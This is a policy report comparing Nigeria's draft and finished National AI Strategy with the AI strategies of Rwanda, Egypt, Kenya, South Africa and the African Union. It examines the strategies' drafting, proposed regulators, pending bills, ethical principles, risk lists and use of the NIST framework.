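# Nigeria's draft National AI Strategy compared with other African AI strategies

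## The documents compared and where each stands

Nigeria's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy is the federal government's plan for building, using and governing artificial intelligence (AI). The Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy (the ministry) issued a draft for public comment in August 2024 and published the finished version, which covers 2025 to 2029, on 19 September 2025. Rwanda has had a national AI policy since 2023, and Egypt and Kenya have strategies that run to 2030. South Africa published a draft policy in April 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later. The African Union (AU), the organisation of the continent's 55 states, has a Continental AI Strategy.

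The National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA) is the ministry's agency for information technology policy and regulation. It runs the National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (NCAIR), a research and training centre set up in 2020, which received the public's comments on the draft. Bosun Tijani, the minister who convened the drafting, was still in office in November 2026, when *FG laying solid AI foundation for businesses to thrive* (Jeremiah, 2026) reported him as saying that government reforms need private investment to produce jobs.

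### Strategy, policy and law

A national AI strategy sets goals and names projects meant to reach them. A policy sets out the government's approach, such as the principles officials should apply when they buy or approve an AI system. Of the three, only a law places duties on companies, which a regulator or court can enforce. If a Nigerian bank lets software alone reject a loan application, for example, the customer's remedy comes from the Nigeria Data Protection Act 2023, not the draft strategy. The Act gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, and the bank must give them a way to bring in a human and contest the result.

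The Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy's draft *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024* (2024) lists a national AI policy framework and the reform of existing laws as later steps. Buza and Taha (2026), in *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach*, found several AI bills in the National Assembly but no AI act as of July 2026. The Assembly has also published a bill with a chapter on regulating AI and other emerging technologies, alongside chapters on matters such as cybersecurity. The strategy cannot bind companies, but that chapter could if the Assembly passed the bill.

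Rwanda calls its document a policy and Nigeria calls its own a strategy, but Buza and Taha reasonably count both as the same kind of document. Seven of the nine African countries they track have adopted at least one such document, but none has a comprehensive AI law.

### How the ministry made the draft

In 2023 the ministry announced in a white paper that it would seek out leading AI researchers of Nigerian descent around the world to help write a strategy. A workshop followed from 15 to 18 April 2024. More than 120 people took part, including policymakers, researchers, industry experts and start-up founders from Nigeria and abroad.

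They split into eight working groups:

- talent and workforce development
- research and innovation
- adoption and sector focus
- policy and governance
- infrastructure and ecosystems
- international collaboration and engagement
- ethics and social impact
- safety and regulation

The participants first agreed on a national vision. Each group then set goals for its own subject, chose initiatives, and worked out the resources, partners and time each would need. After every stage the groups presented to one another, partly to catch overlaps. The last task was to draw up a roadmap for each subject, with timelines, performance indicators and someone responsible for each initiative. Hardly any of that planning is in the draft, whose implementation plan is four headings with no text.

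There are other signs that the ministry published the draft before finishing it. The foreword and the closing call to action are blank. In its own introduction, the fourth pillar is labelled the third. A diagram near the end shows a different set of five pillars from the main text, with none for infrastructure, presumably because it was left over from an earlier version. The written account of how each group's work fed into the pillars covers only seven of the eight groups. It omits safety and regulation, which appears only in the diagram. Because the document has so many other gaps and errors, this omission is weak evidence that anyone decided to play safety down.

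### What the draft contains

The vision is for Nigeria to become one of the world's leading countries in putting AI to use, while developing it ethically and for the benefit of the whole population. It covers 2024 to 2028, although the question at the workshop was what Nigeria should achieve by 2030. The vision has three objectives. The first is economic growth and competitiveness, which includes productivity, new industries and foreign investment. The second is social development and inclusion, meaning better access to health care, education and financial services. The third is technological advancement and leadership, which includes home-grown expertise and, somewhat oddly, the ethical and regulatory frameworks.

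Five pillars turn the objectives into 32 numbered measures, which the drafters called strategies or initiatives.

| Pillar of the draft | Measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Building foundational AI infrastructure | 4 | National high-performance computing centres; tax breaks for investors |
| Building and sustaining a world-class AI ecosystem | 7 | Alliance with leading foreign research institutions; start-up accelerators |
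| Accelerating AI adoption and sector transformation | 12 | Adoption roadmaps for individual industries; an open data initiative; a research fund |
| Ensuring responsible and ethical AI development | 5 | An ethics expert group; a study of which jobs AI threatens |
| Developing a robust AI governance framework | 4 | A regulatory body; a risk management framework |

Nineteen of the 32 measures fall under the ecosystem and adoption pillars, and nine fall under ethics and governance. Counting measures is a crude way to judge priorities, since creating one regulator may matter more than holding a dozen hackathons, but the split fits the document's overall tone, which is that of a development plan. Compute (the processors, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI systems) has its own pillar but few measures.

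Most of the measures have no number attached. The main exception is in a text box on young people. The ministry wanted at least 70% of the workforce aged 16 to 35 to have AI-related skills, and expected this to cut unemployment by five percentage points. The document does not show how the second figure was derived from the first.

Nigeria's draft National AI Strategy relied heavily on templates from the World Economic Forum, the consultancy BCG, Google and UNESCO for guidance on how to write a strategy. Its section on lessons from other countries covers three cases. Italy concentrated on bringing AI into public administration. Japan planned three phases, beginning with AI in chosen fields, then wider public use, and finally systems that connect the fields. Ten Nordic and Baltic governments agreed to cooperate on skills, access to data, ethics and technical standards, and to avoid unnecessary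 regulation. The source cited at the end of that passage is an overview from 2018, so the lessons were about six years old when the draft was written.

Nigeria's draft National AI Strategy describes no other African AI strategy and does not mention the AU's Continental AI Strategy. It notes that Kenya and South Africa attract more venture capital for AI than Nigeria does. It mentions the AU briefly as a forum where Nigeria might find partners, and cites the AU's development agency for an estimate that AI could double the growth rate of Africa's economy by 2035.

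Timing probably explains that last gap. The draft's access dates for its online sources are all 12 or 13 June 2024. The AU adopted its strategy in July, so the research was over by then, though the ministry could still have added a line about it before publishing in August. The other gaps can't be explained this way, because Rwanda's policy was a year old when the workshop met and Egypt had published its first national AI strategy in 2021. Both governments had faced many of the same problems with power, skills and money, so their experience was arguably more useful to Nigeria than Japan's.

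### From the draft to the 2025 strategy

Press reports and official records give several different dates for the finished strategy because they refer to different events. After the draft came out, the ministry gathered public feedback and held expert reviews and online sessions until January 2025, according to OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2026), a database entry supplied by Nigeria's contact point. The government held a launch in Lagos in April 2025, which Ozibo (2025) reported on 16 April in *Nigeria launches National AI Strategy to drive AI development and productivity*. The ministry released the text five months later, on 19 September 2025, as a "living document" that it expects to revise, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Nigeria*, an entry in a tracker of digital regulation. The tracker also lists that day as the date the executive branch adopted the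 strategy.

In March 2026, Tijani told a conference in Lagos that the strategy was "no longer a draft". Techeconomy's *Tijani* (2026) added that the National Assembly would give final approval within weeks, and that the strategy would supply legal and regulatory backing for AI. This is hard to reconcile with the other evidence, because a ministry does not need a vote of parliament to publish a non-binding plan, and it had already published this one. The outlet's direct quotes from Tijani concern only the end of drafting. The approval may have referred to one of the AI bills, or the minister may have also wanted a political endorsement. Buza and Taha's survey four months later recorded no such approval and described the strategy as non-binding. The 2025 strategy is therefore best treated as finished government policy that is not backed by statute.

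NCAIR's *NAIS @ 2 Years Impact Story Ecosystem Compilation* (2026) marks two years of the strategy in April 2026, which implies a fourth starting point, the workshop. Its headline figures, such as more than 700,000 people reached by AI training, therefore include activity from before the text was finished. Tijani warns in the foreword that not every activity in the collection "can or should be attributed directly to the Strategy document itself".

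The ministry made few changes to the text in thirteen months of work. The three objectives, the five pillars, and the targets for skills and unemployment are the same. The strategy now covers 2025–2029 instead of 2024–2028. Buza and Taha count 34 measures, up from 32 in the draft. Nigeria's contact point also told the OECD that a mechanism for monitoring progress exists, whereas the draft had only a heading for one.

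References 30 to 72 in NCAIR's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the published copy of the 2025 strategy, are the same as the draft's, in the same order and still with access dates from June 2024. One new item, a data governance framework, follows them. The evidence in that part of the list was therefore more than a year old when the strategy was published, which is a long time in AI.

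The ministry added a list of contributors to the 2025 strategy, whereas the draft had thanked only a handful of institutions by name. The list has 151 entries, with one man listed twice. A large share of the entries are from universities, and nine are from Data Science Nigeria, a non-profit that trains AI specialists. Among foreign technology companies, Huawei has seven entries, and Meta and Microsoft have five each. One contributor came from Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, so the drafters could have drawn on at least some knowledge of Rwanda's approach.

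### The strategies and policies of the other governments

None of the documents in the table below is binding on companies. They differ more in how settled they are.

| Document | Date | Standing in December 2026 | Period | Main aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda, National AI Policy | 2023 | In effect | From 2023 | Skills, infrastructure, data, use of AI by the state and by firms, ethical guidelines |
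| Egypt, first national strategy | 2021 | Superseded | Until the 2025 edition | AI in government and development, skills, international cooperation |
| Egypt, second edition | 2025 | In effect | 2025–2030 | Governance, technology, data, infrastructure, ecosystem, talent |
| Kenya, AI Strategy | 2025 | In effect | 2025–2030 | Digital infrastructure, data, research and innovation |
| South Africa, policy framework | 2024 | Groundwork for a full policy | None stated | Principles and priorities for the later policy |
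| South Africa, draft National AI Policy | April 2026 | Withdrawn | None | National priorities and norms, plans for individual sectors |
| AU, Continental AI Strategy | July 2024 | In effect, as guidance to member states | 2025–2030 | Human capital, innovation, regulatory frameworks |

Kenya's sequence of steps is the closest to Nigeria's. Its government first adopted a strategy, with a separate implementation roadmap. A broader policy on AI and emerging technologies was still a draft open for public comment in July 2026, and an AI bill has been before the Senate since February 2026. Egypt has gone furthest in one respect, since it is on the second edition of its strategy and has issued a national AI governance framework to accompany it. Ghana, which Buza and Taha also cover, has a strategy for 2025 to 2035, a longer period than any of these.

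The Continental AI Strategy is the AU's guide for governments on what their own strategies should contain, and it does not bind Nigeria or any other country. Nigeria has still backed it indirectly through the Africa Declaration on AI, which summit delegates signed in April 2025. The declaration commits its supporters to national policies in line with the continental strategy.

### South Africa's withdrawn draft

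South Africa's most detailed AI document, a draft policy, no longer has any official standing. Cabinet approved it for public comment in a decision dated 25 March 2026, which it combined with a special sitting on 1 April. The government gazetted the draft on 10 April and gave the public until 10 June to respond. It built on the 2024 framework and added a principle of fairness between generations, under which AI should serve people not yet born as well as those alive now.

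News24 then found that several academic journals in the reference list did not exist. On 26 April Solly Malatsi, the minister of communications and digital technologies, withdrew the draft. SAnews, the government's news service, carried his statement in *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). He said an internal inquiry had confirmed the fictitious sources, and that the most plausible explanation was that AI-generated citations had been included without verification. He called the failure more than a technical issue because it had damaged the credibility of the whole draft, and he promised consequences for those responsible for drafting and quality control. By September he had conceded that his department had not examined the references, an admission quoted in the title of Whitehead's *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (2026).

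The formal withdrawal took longer. SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) reported Cabinet's agreement on 5 June. It dated the draft's publication to March, but that is when Cabinet approved the draft, not when it was gazetted. According to ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026), the notice that legally ended the draft is dated 12 June and took effect that day. The draft therefore formally stayed open for comment for its full two months, though the minister had disowned it for most of that time.

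South Africa had not replaced its earlier draft AI policy by early December 2026. The drafting team had a deadline of 30 November, and van Rooyen (2026), in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*, reported that the new text should reach Cabinet by March 2027, months later than the government had promised. The public will see it only after Cabinet clears it for comment, so a final policy will take longer still. Whitehead (2026), in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*, reported that in November officials told parliament's communications committee they had no mandate to brief it on the redraft. The MPs were considering at the time whether South Africa should have a dedicated AI act.

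The 2024 framework is therefore South Africa's latest policy text that has not been withdrawn, which makes it the main basis for comparison with Nigeria. The withdrawn draft is still a useful record of what officials were proposing in early 2026, but it does not commit the government to anything, and the redraft may omit any part of it.

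## Who would govern AI, and how the plans would be carried out

South Africa's withdrawn draft would have created three new AI bodies. In Nigeria's draft, the Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy proposed two, an ethics group and a regulator. Nigeria's 2025 strategy keeps both, according to the OECD's database entry, but neither existed in July 2026, the cut-off date for Buza and Taha's survey.

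### The ethics group and the regulator

The draft gives the ethics body two names, AI Ethics Expert Group and National AI Ethics Commission, joined by a slash. It leaves unclear which kind of body is meant. An expert group usually gives advice that a minister can ignore, while a commission often has a statute, a staff and formal powers. Members would come from universities, industry, government and civil society, and would guide how Nigeria's ethical principles for AI are written and used.

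The group's role sounds advisory, but the draft's expected outcomes also include the group overseeing how AI is developed and deployed, which would require more power. If a hospital bought a diagnostic system that worked badly for some patients, an advisory group could publish a recommendation about such systems. To oversee the hospital, the group would need the right to demand its test results and act on them, and nothing in the draft gives the group that right.

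The regulator's tasks are clearer. It would oversee the national AI principles, ensure that organisations comply with ethical standards, mediate disputes, and "adjudicate, review, and evaluate" uses of AI. Adjudicating goes further than mediating, because an adjudicator decides a dispute instead of helping the two sides agree. Without a law behind the decision, the losing side can ignore it. The draft National AI Strategy calls the body independent and, one sentence later, a "cross-functional AI governance group", which sounds more like a committee inside a company.

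For both bodies the draft leaves out:

- the law that would create them
- who would appoint and dismiss the members
- the budget
- the penalty for an organisation that does not comply

The draft proposes legislative reform, but its examples are measures such as retraining, unemployment benefits and affordable internet access, not a regulator. It also doesn't divide the work between the two bodies, which would both deal with ethical standards. This overlap may have come from the workshop, where ethics and regulation had separate groups. AI projects would go through an ethics assessment before deployment, but the draft names nobody to carry it out. A strategy can reasonably leave the details of a regulator to a later law, but this one assigns nobody to write that law.

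### The blank implementation plan

The draft's implementation chapter has four empty headings: governance structure and coordination, milestones and timelines, monitoring and evaluation, and resources and funding. The appendix describes the working groups' roadmaps, so the ministry presumably had material for most of the page but either had not finished editing it or had not agreed on it.

The rest of the draft does little to make up for this. A diagram of how the government would manage risks to the strategy ends with a step called "monitor and review", but no one is assigned to carry it out and it has no dates. A few outcomes, such as an increase in the number of skilled AI professionals, have a five-year timeframe but no starting figure or target.

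Digital Watch's summary, *Nigirian National AI Strategy (NAIS) 2024*, wrongly says that the draft has a clear roadmap with defined timelines, indicators and responsible entities. The error probably comes from reading the appendix's account of the workshop as a description of the plan itself.

The 2025 strategy seems to fill the gap only in part. Its 34 "implementation strategies" succeed the draft's 32 measures, so they are mostly a list of actions rather than a schedule for carrying them out. The OECD's more helpful entry names the ministry as leader and NITDA as a key implementing body, and records that an evaluation is planned but has not happened. It does not identify who must report on progress under the monitoring mechanism, how often, or against which milestones.

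Work has gone ahead anyway. The *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* report, as described by Balogun in the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay, found Nigeria's implementation impressive, citing multilingual AI models and innovation hubs, but found committed funding lacking. NCAIR's two-year compilation also has entries on governance, including a University of Lagos policy on AI in academia, a fact-checking platform and the training group AI Safety Nigeria. Other organisations did much of this work. Without milestones, a list of achievements also can't show whether the government is late.

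Other help with delivery is informal. At the April 2025 launch, the minister unveiled the Nigerian Artificial Intelligence Collective, which Ozibo described as a community of practice that would support implementation. It can share advice but can't make ministries meet deadlines. NITDA's director general, Kashifu Inuwa Abdullahi, has since announced a shift from making policy to implementing it. According to Tech and Biz, the next phase would bring guidelines and regulatory frameworks.

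NITDA has shown that it can write a proper plan for its own use of AI. Buza and Taha describe its 18-month AI Transformation Roadmap of March 2025, which aimed to halve document processing time and have 80% of staff using AI tools. The national strategy needed a similar plan for each of its measures.

### How the other governments assign the work

Of the four comparison countries, only Egypt clearly has a high-level AI council. The table shows the situation in mid-2026.

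| Country | Main bodies | Standing | Role | Delivery plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Ethics group and independent regulator | Planned | Advice, oversight, compliance and disputes | Blank in the draft; monitoring reported for the 2025 strategy |
| Egypt | National Council for AI, Quantum Computing and Emerging Technologies | Exists | Oversees the strategy and recommends policy measures | Indicators and continuous review in the first edition |
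| Rwanda | National AI Agency | Has Cabinet approval | Promotes AI development and adoption | A time period and lead institution for each activity |
| Kenya | Office of the AI Commissioner, with an advisory committee | In a Senate bill | Part of a proposed system for regulating AI | Separate implementation roadmap |
| South Africa | AI commission, ethics board and regulatory authority | Withdrawn with the draft policy | None at present | Depends on the redraft |

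Egypt's council, chaired by the communications minister, sits under the Cabinet and brings together several institutions. It identifies national priorities and can recommend technical, legal and economic measures. This makes a body with some influence across government responsible for the strategy, which Nigeria's draft did not do. However, the minister also runs the ministry that published the strategy, and so is partly checking that ministry's own work.

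Karanja's 2024 study for the Kenyan research centre CIPIT, *Informed approach to the design and formulation of Artificial Intelligence National Strategy*, described how Egypt organised the delivery of its first AI strategy. Officials sorted goals by maturity into those to execute, plan or still explore. They tracked the strategy's total impact, its "thought leadership" and how well the government carried it out, using quantitative and qualitative evidence. Thought leadership is hard to measure, but the other two are what Nigeria's draft needed under its monitoring heading, which was left blank.

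Rwanda's policy is even more concrete. It sets a period and names a responsible institution for each activity, such as a feasibility study on infrastructure for sharing data. The policy also announced a Presidential Council on AI to advise government and business, planned a responsible AI office, and gave the country's utilities regulator a role. Buza and Taha list only the agency and the council among Rwanda's AI institutions, so the agency may have taken over the planned office's work.

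Kenya has no AI regulator yet. A bill before its Senate would create an AI commissioner and require risk and human rights assessments, record-keeping and human oversight. South Africa is further behind, because the document proposing its commission, ethics board and regulator has been withdrawn. That plan separated ethics from regulation much as Nigeria's does, but added a commission.

The African Union's commissioner for infrastructure and energy led the preparation of its continental strategy, according to the *Continental AI Strategy* (2024), but national governments are responsible for carrying it out. The strategy encourages them to develop regulatory frameworks and calls for an African Charter on Trustworthy AI. The 2025 Africa Declaration added a commitment to create an Africa AI Council and an Africa AI Fund.

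Reporting on progress is also weak in many other African countries. OECD's *AI governance in Africa*, which draws on a March 2026 workshop in Nairobi with senior officials from 12 countries, found that clear mandates, coordination between ministries and monitoring were still emerging in most of them.

### Two wider comparisons

Buza and Taha compared institutions in nine countries: the five in the table plus Algeria, Ethiopia, Ghana and Morocco. They used the database of Digital Policy Alert, which logs each policy event since 2020 and checks it against primary sources. They present the result as an overview of that database, not a definitive legal assessment.

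All nine governments have set up an AI body, announced one or proposed one in a bill or draft policy, but these bodies differ in role and status. Algeria has a scientific council that makes recommendations, and Ethiopia has an institute that does research and formulates policy. Ghana has announced a Responsible AI Authority, but it does not yet operate independently. Morocco's two proposed bodies depend on bills. Buza and Taha do not describe any existing AI body in the nine countries as having the power to fine a company or suspend a system. Nigeria's lack of a dedicated regulator is therefore typical of the region.

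Karanja tried to measure the quality of five strategies in a desk study. She scored each from 0 to 100% on data protection and ethics, stakeholder involvement, skills, investment in core industries, and international collaboration, then averaged the scores. Egypt averaged 75%, Rwanda 74%, Nigeria 63%, Benin 62% and Mauritius 56%. Nigeria scored highest on skills (70%) and lowest on data protection and ethics (55%). Her main criticism of Nigeria's strategy was that it lacked detailed implementation plans.

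That criticism is right, but the scores deserve little weight. They rest on one researcher's judgement, with peer review, and none of the five indicators directly covers regulators or monitoring. Karanja counted four pillars in Nigeria's draft and left out the fifth, which contains the regulator. She also credited the draft with "evidence of implementation plans" on three indicators, which is hard to reconcile with her conclusion. She suggested aligning the draft with a 2019 data protection regulation, although Nigeria passed a full Data Protection Act in 2023 and the draft refers to it. She also miscalculated the average of the five scores for Mauritius, which is about 58, not 56. For Egypt, she scored the 2021 strategy, which has since been replaced.

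### Nigeria's AI Trust and the bills

According to Buza and Taha, the Nigerian government established a National AI Trust in February 2025, made up of ten AI experts and government ministers. Its job is to raise resources, guide AI development and provide oversight. The Trust was in neither of the draft's proposals, and because ministers are members, it can't be the independent regulator that the draft described.

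It is also unclear how far the Trust has progressed. On 19 June 2026, sixteen months after the Trust's reported creation, Whitehead (2026) reported in *Nigeria Launches Vision for National AI Trust* that Tijani had launched his "vision" for it and had called it the first institution of its kind in the world. Ministers do not usually launch a vision for a body that is already operating, so the Trust may have existed mainly as an announcement until then, or Tijani may have been relaunching it in a different form.

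A regulator with real powers needs a statute, and members of the National Assembly have been trying to write one for five years. Adaramola, in *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation*, traces the attempts back to a 2021 bill for a research and regulatory agency, which did not complete its passage. Two more bills reached first reading in 2023, and in December 2024 legislators merged the earlier proposals for a second reading. As of July 2026 three AI bills were before the Assembly:

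- SB 731, in the Senate since February 2025, would create a National AI Commission as a standalone regulator.
- HB 1810, in the House of Representatives since October 2024, combines four proposals, including a National AI Regulatory Authority to enforce standards and an institute for AI and robotics studies.
- HB 2567, in the House since October 2025, would set rules for developing, deploying and governing AI.

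The full texts of these bills are not public, according to Buza and Taha, so it is impossible to compare how independent the commission and the authority would be, or to tell what would happen if both bills passed.

The National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill would instead put NITDA in charge of governing AI. Most of the bill concerns matters such as electronic records and online transactions, but it also covers AI systems in government and business. Developers and organisations using AI would have to manage risks in proportion to the possible harm. The bill does not sort systems into risk classes. NITDA would write the detailed regulations, considering factors such as how severe the damage could be, whether it is reversible and how far a human can intervene. The bill would also create a regulatory sandbox, in which companies could test new products under supervision.

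Adaramola lists the enforcement powers, which are the most specific in any of the Nigerian proposals. NITDA could audit companies, accredit AI auditors, order corrections and suspend systems that pose an imminent risk. Depending on the breach, fines could reach NGN10 million (about $7,300) or 2% of the company's gross revenue in Nigeria for the previous year. The percentage ceiling is higher than the fixed one for any company with revenue above NGN500 million. For a company with revenue of NGN50 billion, it would be NGN1 billion, a hundred times the fixed amount.

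Adaramola concludes that NITDA will have a leading role in AI regulation. This is likely if the bill passes, but SB 731 would give a similar role to a separate commission, and the Assembly has not publicly chosen between the two models.

The E-Governance Bill had its first reading in both chambers in July 2024. The headline of THISDAYLIVE's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (9 July 2026) suggested that it was nearly finished. Buza and Taha's survey, which runs to July 2026, still listed it among the bills before the National Assembly, so this report treats NITDA's proposed powers over companies as pending.

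### A new regulator or stronger existing ones

In its case study, the OECD suggests that where regulatory capacity is limited, improving enforcement by existing bodies may work better than creating new ones, at least at first. Most African countries already have data protection authorities, telecoms regulators and other bodies with relevant mandates, though these have limited skill in assessing AI. The suggestion comes from a two-day workshop, not a test of how different regulators performed.

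Nigeria's experience so far supports it. The binding rules on AI that Buza and Taha found all come from existing laws and regulators:

- A 2025 directive under the Data Protection Act requires organisations using AI on personal data to test tools in low-risk settings, monitor them, and stop using them if they cannot reduce the risks enough.
- The central bank will require financial institutions to run automated anti-money-laundering systems from March 2028, with a yearly independent check of AI models for accuracy, fairness and bias.
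- NITDA must approve federal bodies' purchases of AI-enabled systems worth NGN10 million or more.

A new commission would need years to learn as much about banking as the central bank knows. It would also have to compete for a small pool of specialists with the regulators it was meant to help. The draft cites an estimate that only 3% of Nigeria's IT professionals focus on AI and robotics.

There is still a case for a new regulator. Separate regulators can leave gaps, such as harm from an AI system that processes no personal data and falls outside any supervised industry. They can also conflict with each other. The telecoms regulator's new internet code, due to start in August 2026, would make internet providers notify it before using AI to manage networks or deal with customers. In July the ministry ordered that existing rules on internet platforms and related matters stay unchanged until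 it had a harmonised national policy. By the end of that month the regulator had not announced whether its code would be delayed. Someone needs the authority to settle such conflicts, and neither the draft nor the Trust gives it to anyone.

The E-Governance Bill would partly do this by strengthening an existing agency, NITDA. It would also have NITDA promote AI, help carry out the national strategy, approve government purchases and punish misuse, while answering to the ministry that leads the strategy. If NITDA approved a system for a federal hospital and the system harmed patients, the agency would be investigating its own decision. That conflict of interest is the strongest reason to keep the draft's proposed independent regulator, even if it starts as a small body that reviews the work of others.

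## Ethics and risk in the strategies

Nigeria's draft contains or plans three sets of principles that might serve as standards for whichever body regulates AI. Ten guiding principles accompany the vision, the ethics pillar includes plans for a set of National AI Ethical Principles, and the governance pillar includes plans for a set of National AI Principles. The Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy did not explain how the two planned sets would differ.

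### The principles and the ethics assessment

The ethical principles are meant to reflect "critical Nigerian values". The ministry suggested ten: decoloniality, humanity, solidarity, inclusion, diversity, non-discrimination, transparency, accountability, responsible handling of data, and technical robustness and safety.

Decoloniality, a term from political theory, means undoing the patterns of power and thought that outlasted colonial rule. In discussions of AI, it usually concerns who owns the data, whose languages a system can handle and who profits from it. The draft uses the word once, without defining it. The introduction comes closest to explaining it, with the claim that locally built systems suit African problems better than "externally imposed models" and could help in "rebalancing power structures". The idea is reasonable, but it wouldn't help an official decide whether a ministry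 may buy a foreign chatbot that works well in English and badly in Hausa.

The ethics assessment planned in Nigeria's draft would rely on one standard tool, used before and after deployment. The draft sets no pass mark and no consequence for failing. It also doesn't sort uses by risk, so a student's crop-disease app and a police face-recognition system would presumably go through the same process. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses, such as social scoring, and places extra duties on those it classes as high-risk.

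### Twenty-five risks, and a table about six others

The risk chapter builds on a scheme from the consultancy PwC that divides national-level risks into economic, ethical and societal ones. The ministry added a fourth category for faults in the AI model itself and listed 25 risks across the four.

Some of the risks listed in Nigeria's draft are familiar, such as job displacement, privacy, misinformation and inaccurate models. Others are unusual in a development plan: an AI arms race, concentration of power, "goal alignment risk", "value alignment risk" and "existential risks". Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The draft defines none of these terms, and it lists existential risks alongside the inability to quantify a return on investment.

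The ministry's list of 25 risks omits bias. This must be an oversight, because the draft elsewhere treats bias as one of four main factors in AI risk. The chapter also cites a survey of executives by the consultancy KPMG, and the list includes every risk from that survey except fairness.

The draft then rates the impact and probability of the risks in charts and plots them on a matrix with scales from 0 to 5. It doesn't explain who chose the scores or how. The next table deals with six risks to the strategy's own success, rather than what the government will do about the 25 risks.

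| Risk to the strategy | Likelihood | Impact | Rating | Examples of the planned response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding shortfall | Medium | High | High | Public-private partnerships |
| Lack of skilled workers | Medium | High | High | University degrees, foreign experts |
| Ethical concerns | High | High | Extreme | Ethical principles, regulation, awareness campaigns |
| Data security breaches | Medium | High | High | Encryption, access controls |
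| Slow private adoption | Medium | Medium | Medium | Tax incentives |
| Rapid technological change | High | Medium | High | Monitoring of AI trends |

The "Extreme" rating in the table applies to the risk that problems such as bias and privacy violations will make the public distrust AI, not to the risk that AI will treat people unfairly. One of the three responses, a campaign to promote trust, could succeed without reducing bias.

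The two lists overlap on skills and security, and a few of the other 25 risks get some response elsewhere in the draft. There would be a study of threatened jobs, for example, and support for retraining. A passage in the introduction also recommends testing, monitoring, human oversight and regular audits for AI systems in general. But the draft has no specific measure against:

- misinformation and manipulation
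- concentration of power
- an AI arms race
- goal or value misalignment
- existential risk

Misinformation is the most surprising gap in the strategies, because it has already harmed African elections. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) cites altered audio clips and social media bots that helped inflame ethnic tensions around Kenya's 2022 vote.

Nigeria could do little on its own about an arms race between larger powers, but it takes part in some of the relevant talks. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, it joined 27 other jurisdictions in promising to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, according to Buza and Taha. Those risks include AI that helps to develop biological weapons or evades human oversight. The draft, published three months later, mentions the earlier Bletchley Declaration but not Seoul, so its entry on existential risk omits the commitment most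 relevant to it.

The 2025 strategy probably leaves this gap open. The OECD entry describes a National AI Risk Management Framework covering economic, ethical, societal and technical risks, the same four categories as the draft, which also planned such a framework. NCAIR's copy of the finished text still includes all seven sources behind the draft's risk chapter. Any real answer to the 25 risks therefore depends on the planned framework, and Buza and Taha's July 2026 survey of Nigeria's AI rules and policies did not list one.

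### What the draft takes from the NIST framework

The draft's preferred tool for managing AI risk is the voluntary framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. NIST wrote it for organisations that build or use AI, and divided the work into four functions:

- **Govern:** the organisation sets its policies, makes named people responsible and decides how much risk it will accept. This supports the other three functions.
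- **Map:** it records what the system is for, where it will operate, whom it could affect and what could go wrong.
- **Measure:** it tests for those risks and tracks them, with numbers where possible.
- **Manage:** it decides which risks matter most and acts on them, which can mean switching the system off.

Under the heading "Applying NIST Framework in Nigeria", the ministry named the NIST framework's four functions, praised it as practical and referred readers to NIST's playbook for details, but didn't tell any Nigerian body to apply it. The measure for a national risk framework doesn't mention NIST either. The draft therefore endorses the NIST framework rather than adopting it. Buza and Taha note that the 2025 strategy still refers to the framework.

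The draft also misreports NIST's seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair with harmful bias managed. The draft leaves out only "safe", by which NIST means that a system should not endanger life, health, property or the environment. This was probably a slip, since safety is among the ministry's own suggested principles.

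The draft's change to NIST's wording on fairness may matter more. NIST asks organisations to manage harmful bias, while the draft requires "zero negative biases". No lending or hiring model could meet that standard, and the draft's introduction says that reducing bias can lower accuracy.

### A loan decision under the four functions

Suppose a lender in Lagos uses software to approve or refuse small loans, with no employee involved. Of the applicants in a trial who would have repaid, the software refuses 10% of the men and 20% of the women. The table compares the draft with the binding data protection rules that Buza and Taha describe.

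| Function | What the lender would do under the NIST framework | What the draft offers | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Make a manager answerable for the software and set a limit on unequal errors | Principles still to be written | Compliance with the Data Protection Act |
| Map | Identify who could lose out, such as traders without payslips | A planned ethics assessment | An impact assessment for high-risk uses, including automated decisions |
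| Measure | Find the gap between 10% and 20% | Bias and accuracy named as concerns, with no test or limit | A trial in a low-risk setting before launch |
| Manage | Retrain the software, add a human reviewer or withdraw it | General advice on monitoring and oversight | Monitoring, human review, and withdrawal if the risk stays too high |

The draft column places no duty on the lender. The NIST column might not help the women in this example either, because NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, so the lender could measure the gap and then accept it. The legal duties are stronger, but the central bank's upcoming yearly checks of AI models for bias are part of its anti-money-laundering standards, so they would cover this software only if the lender also used it for that purpose.

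### Babalola's criticism

Olumide Babalola, a Nigerian data protection lawyer, published a critique of the draft soon after the ministry released it in August 2024. He struggled to find a clear statement of the document's purpose. He argued that a national strategy should show how the government will allocate resources to its goals.

He was too harsh about purpose, since the draft has a vision, three objectives and a section on why Nigeria needs a strategy. But he was right about resources, because the draft has a heading for them with no text under it.

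His case on data protection is stronger. He counted three mentions of human rights in the draft and none of the Nigerian constitution, and both counts are correct. He also found that the draft gives the wrong year for the Data Protection Act in one place and cites a copyright act that Nigeria had already replaced. He did not mention that it also dates the competition act to 2020 instead of 2018. These errors are small, but a lawyer would expect a government to cite its own laws correctly.

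Babalola's most important objection is to the draft's claim that the Act "does not particularly address AI-related data concepts". He called this misleading because section 37 restricts decisions made solely by automated means. The draft does connect the Act to AI a few pages later, where it lists collecting only necessary data, using data only for the intended purpose, letting people correct or erase their records, security, and transparency. But it never mentions automated decisions, the part of the Act that would matter most to the refused borrower.

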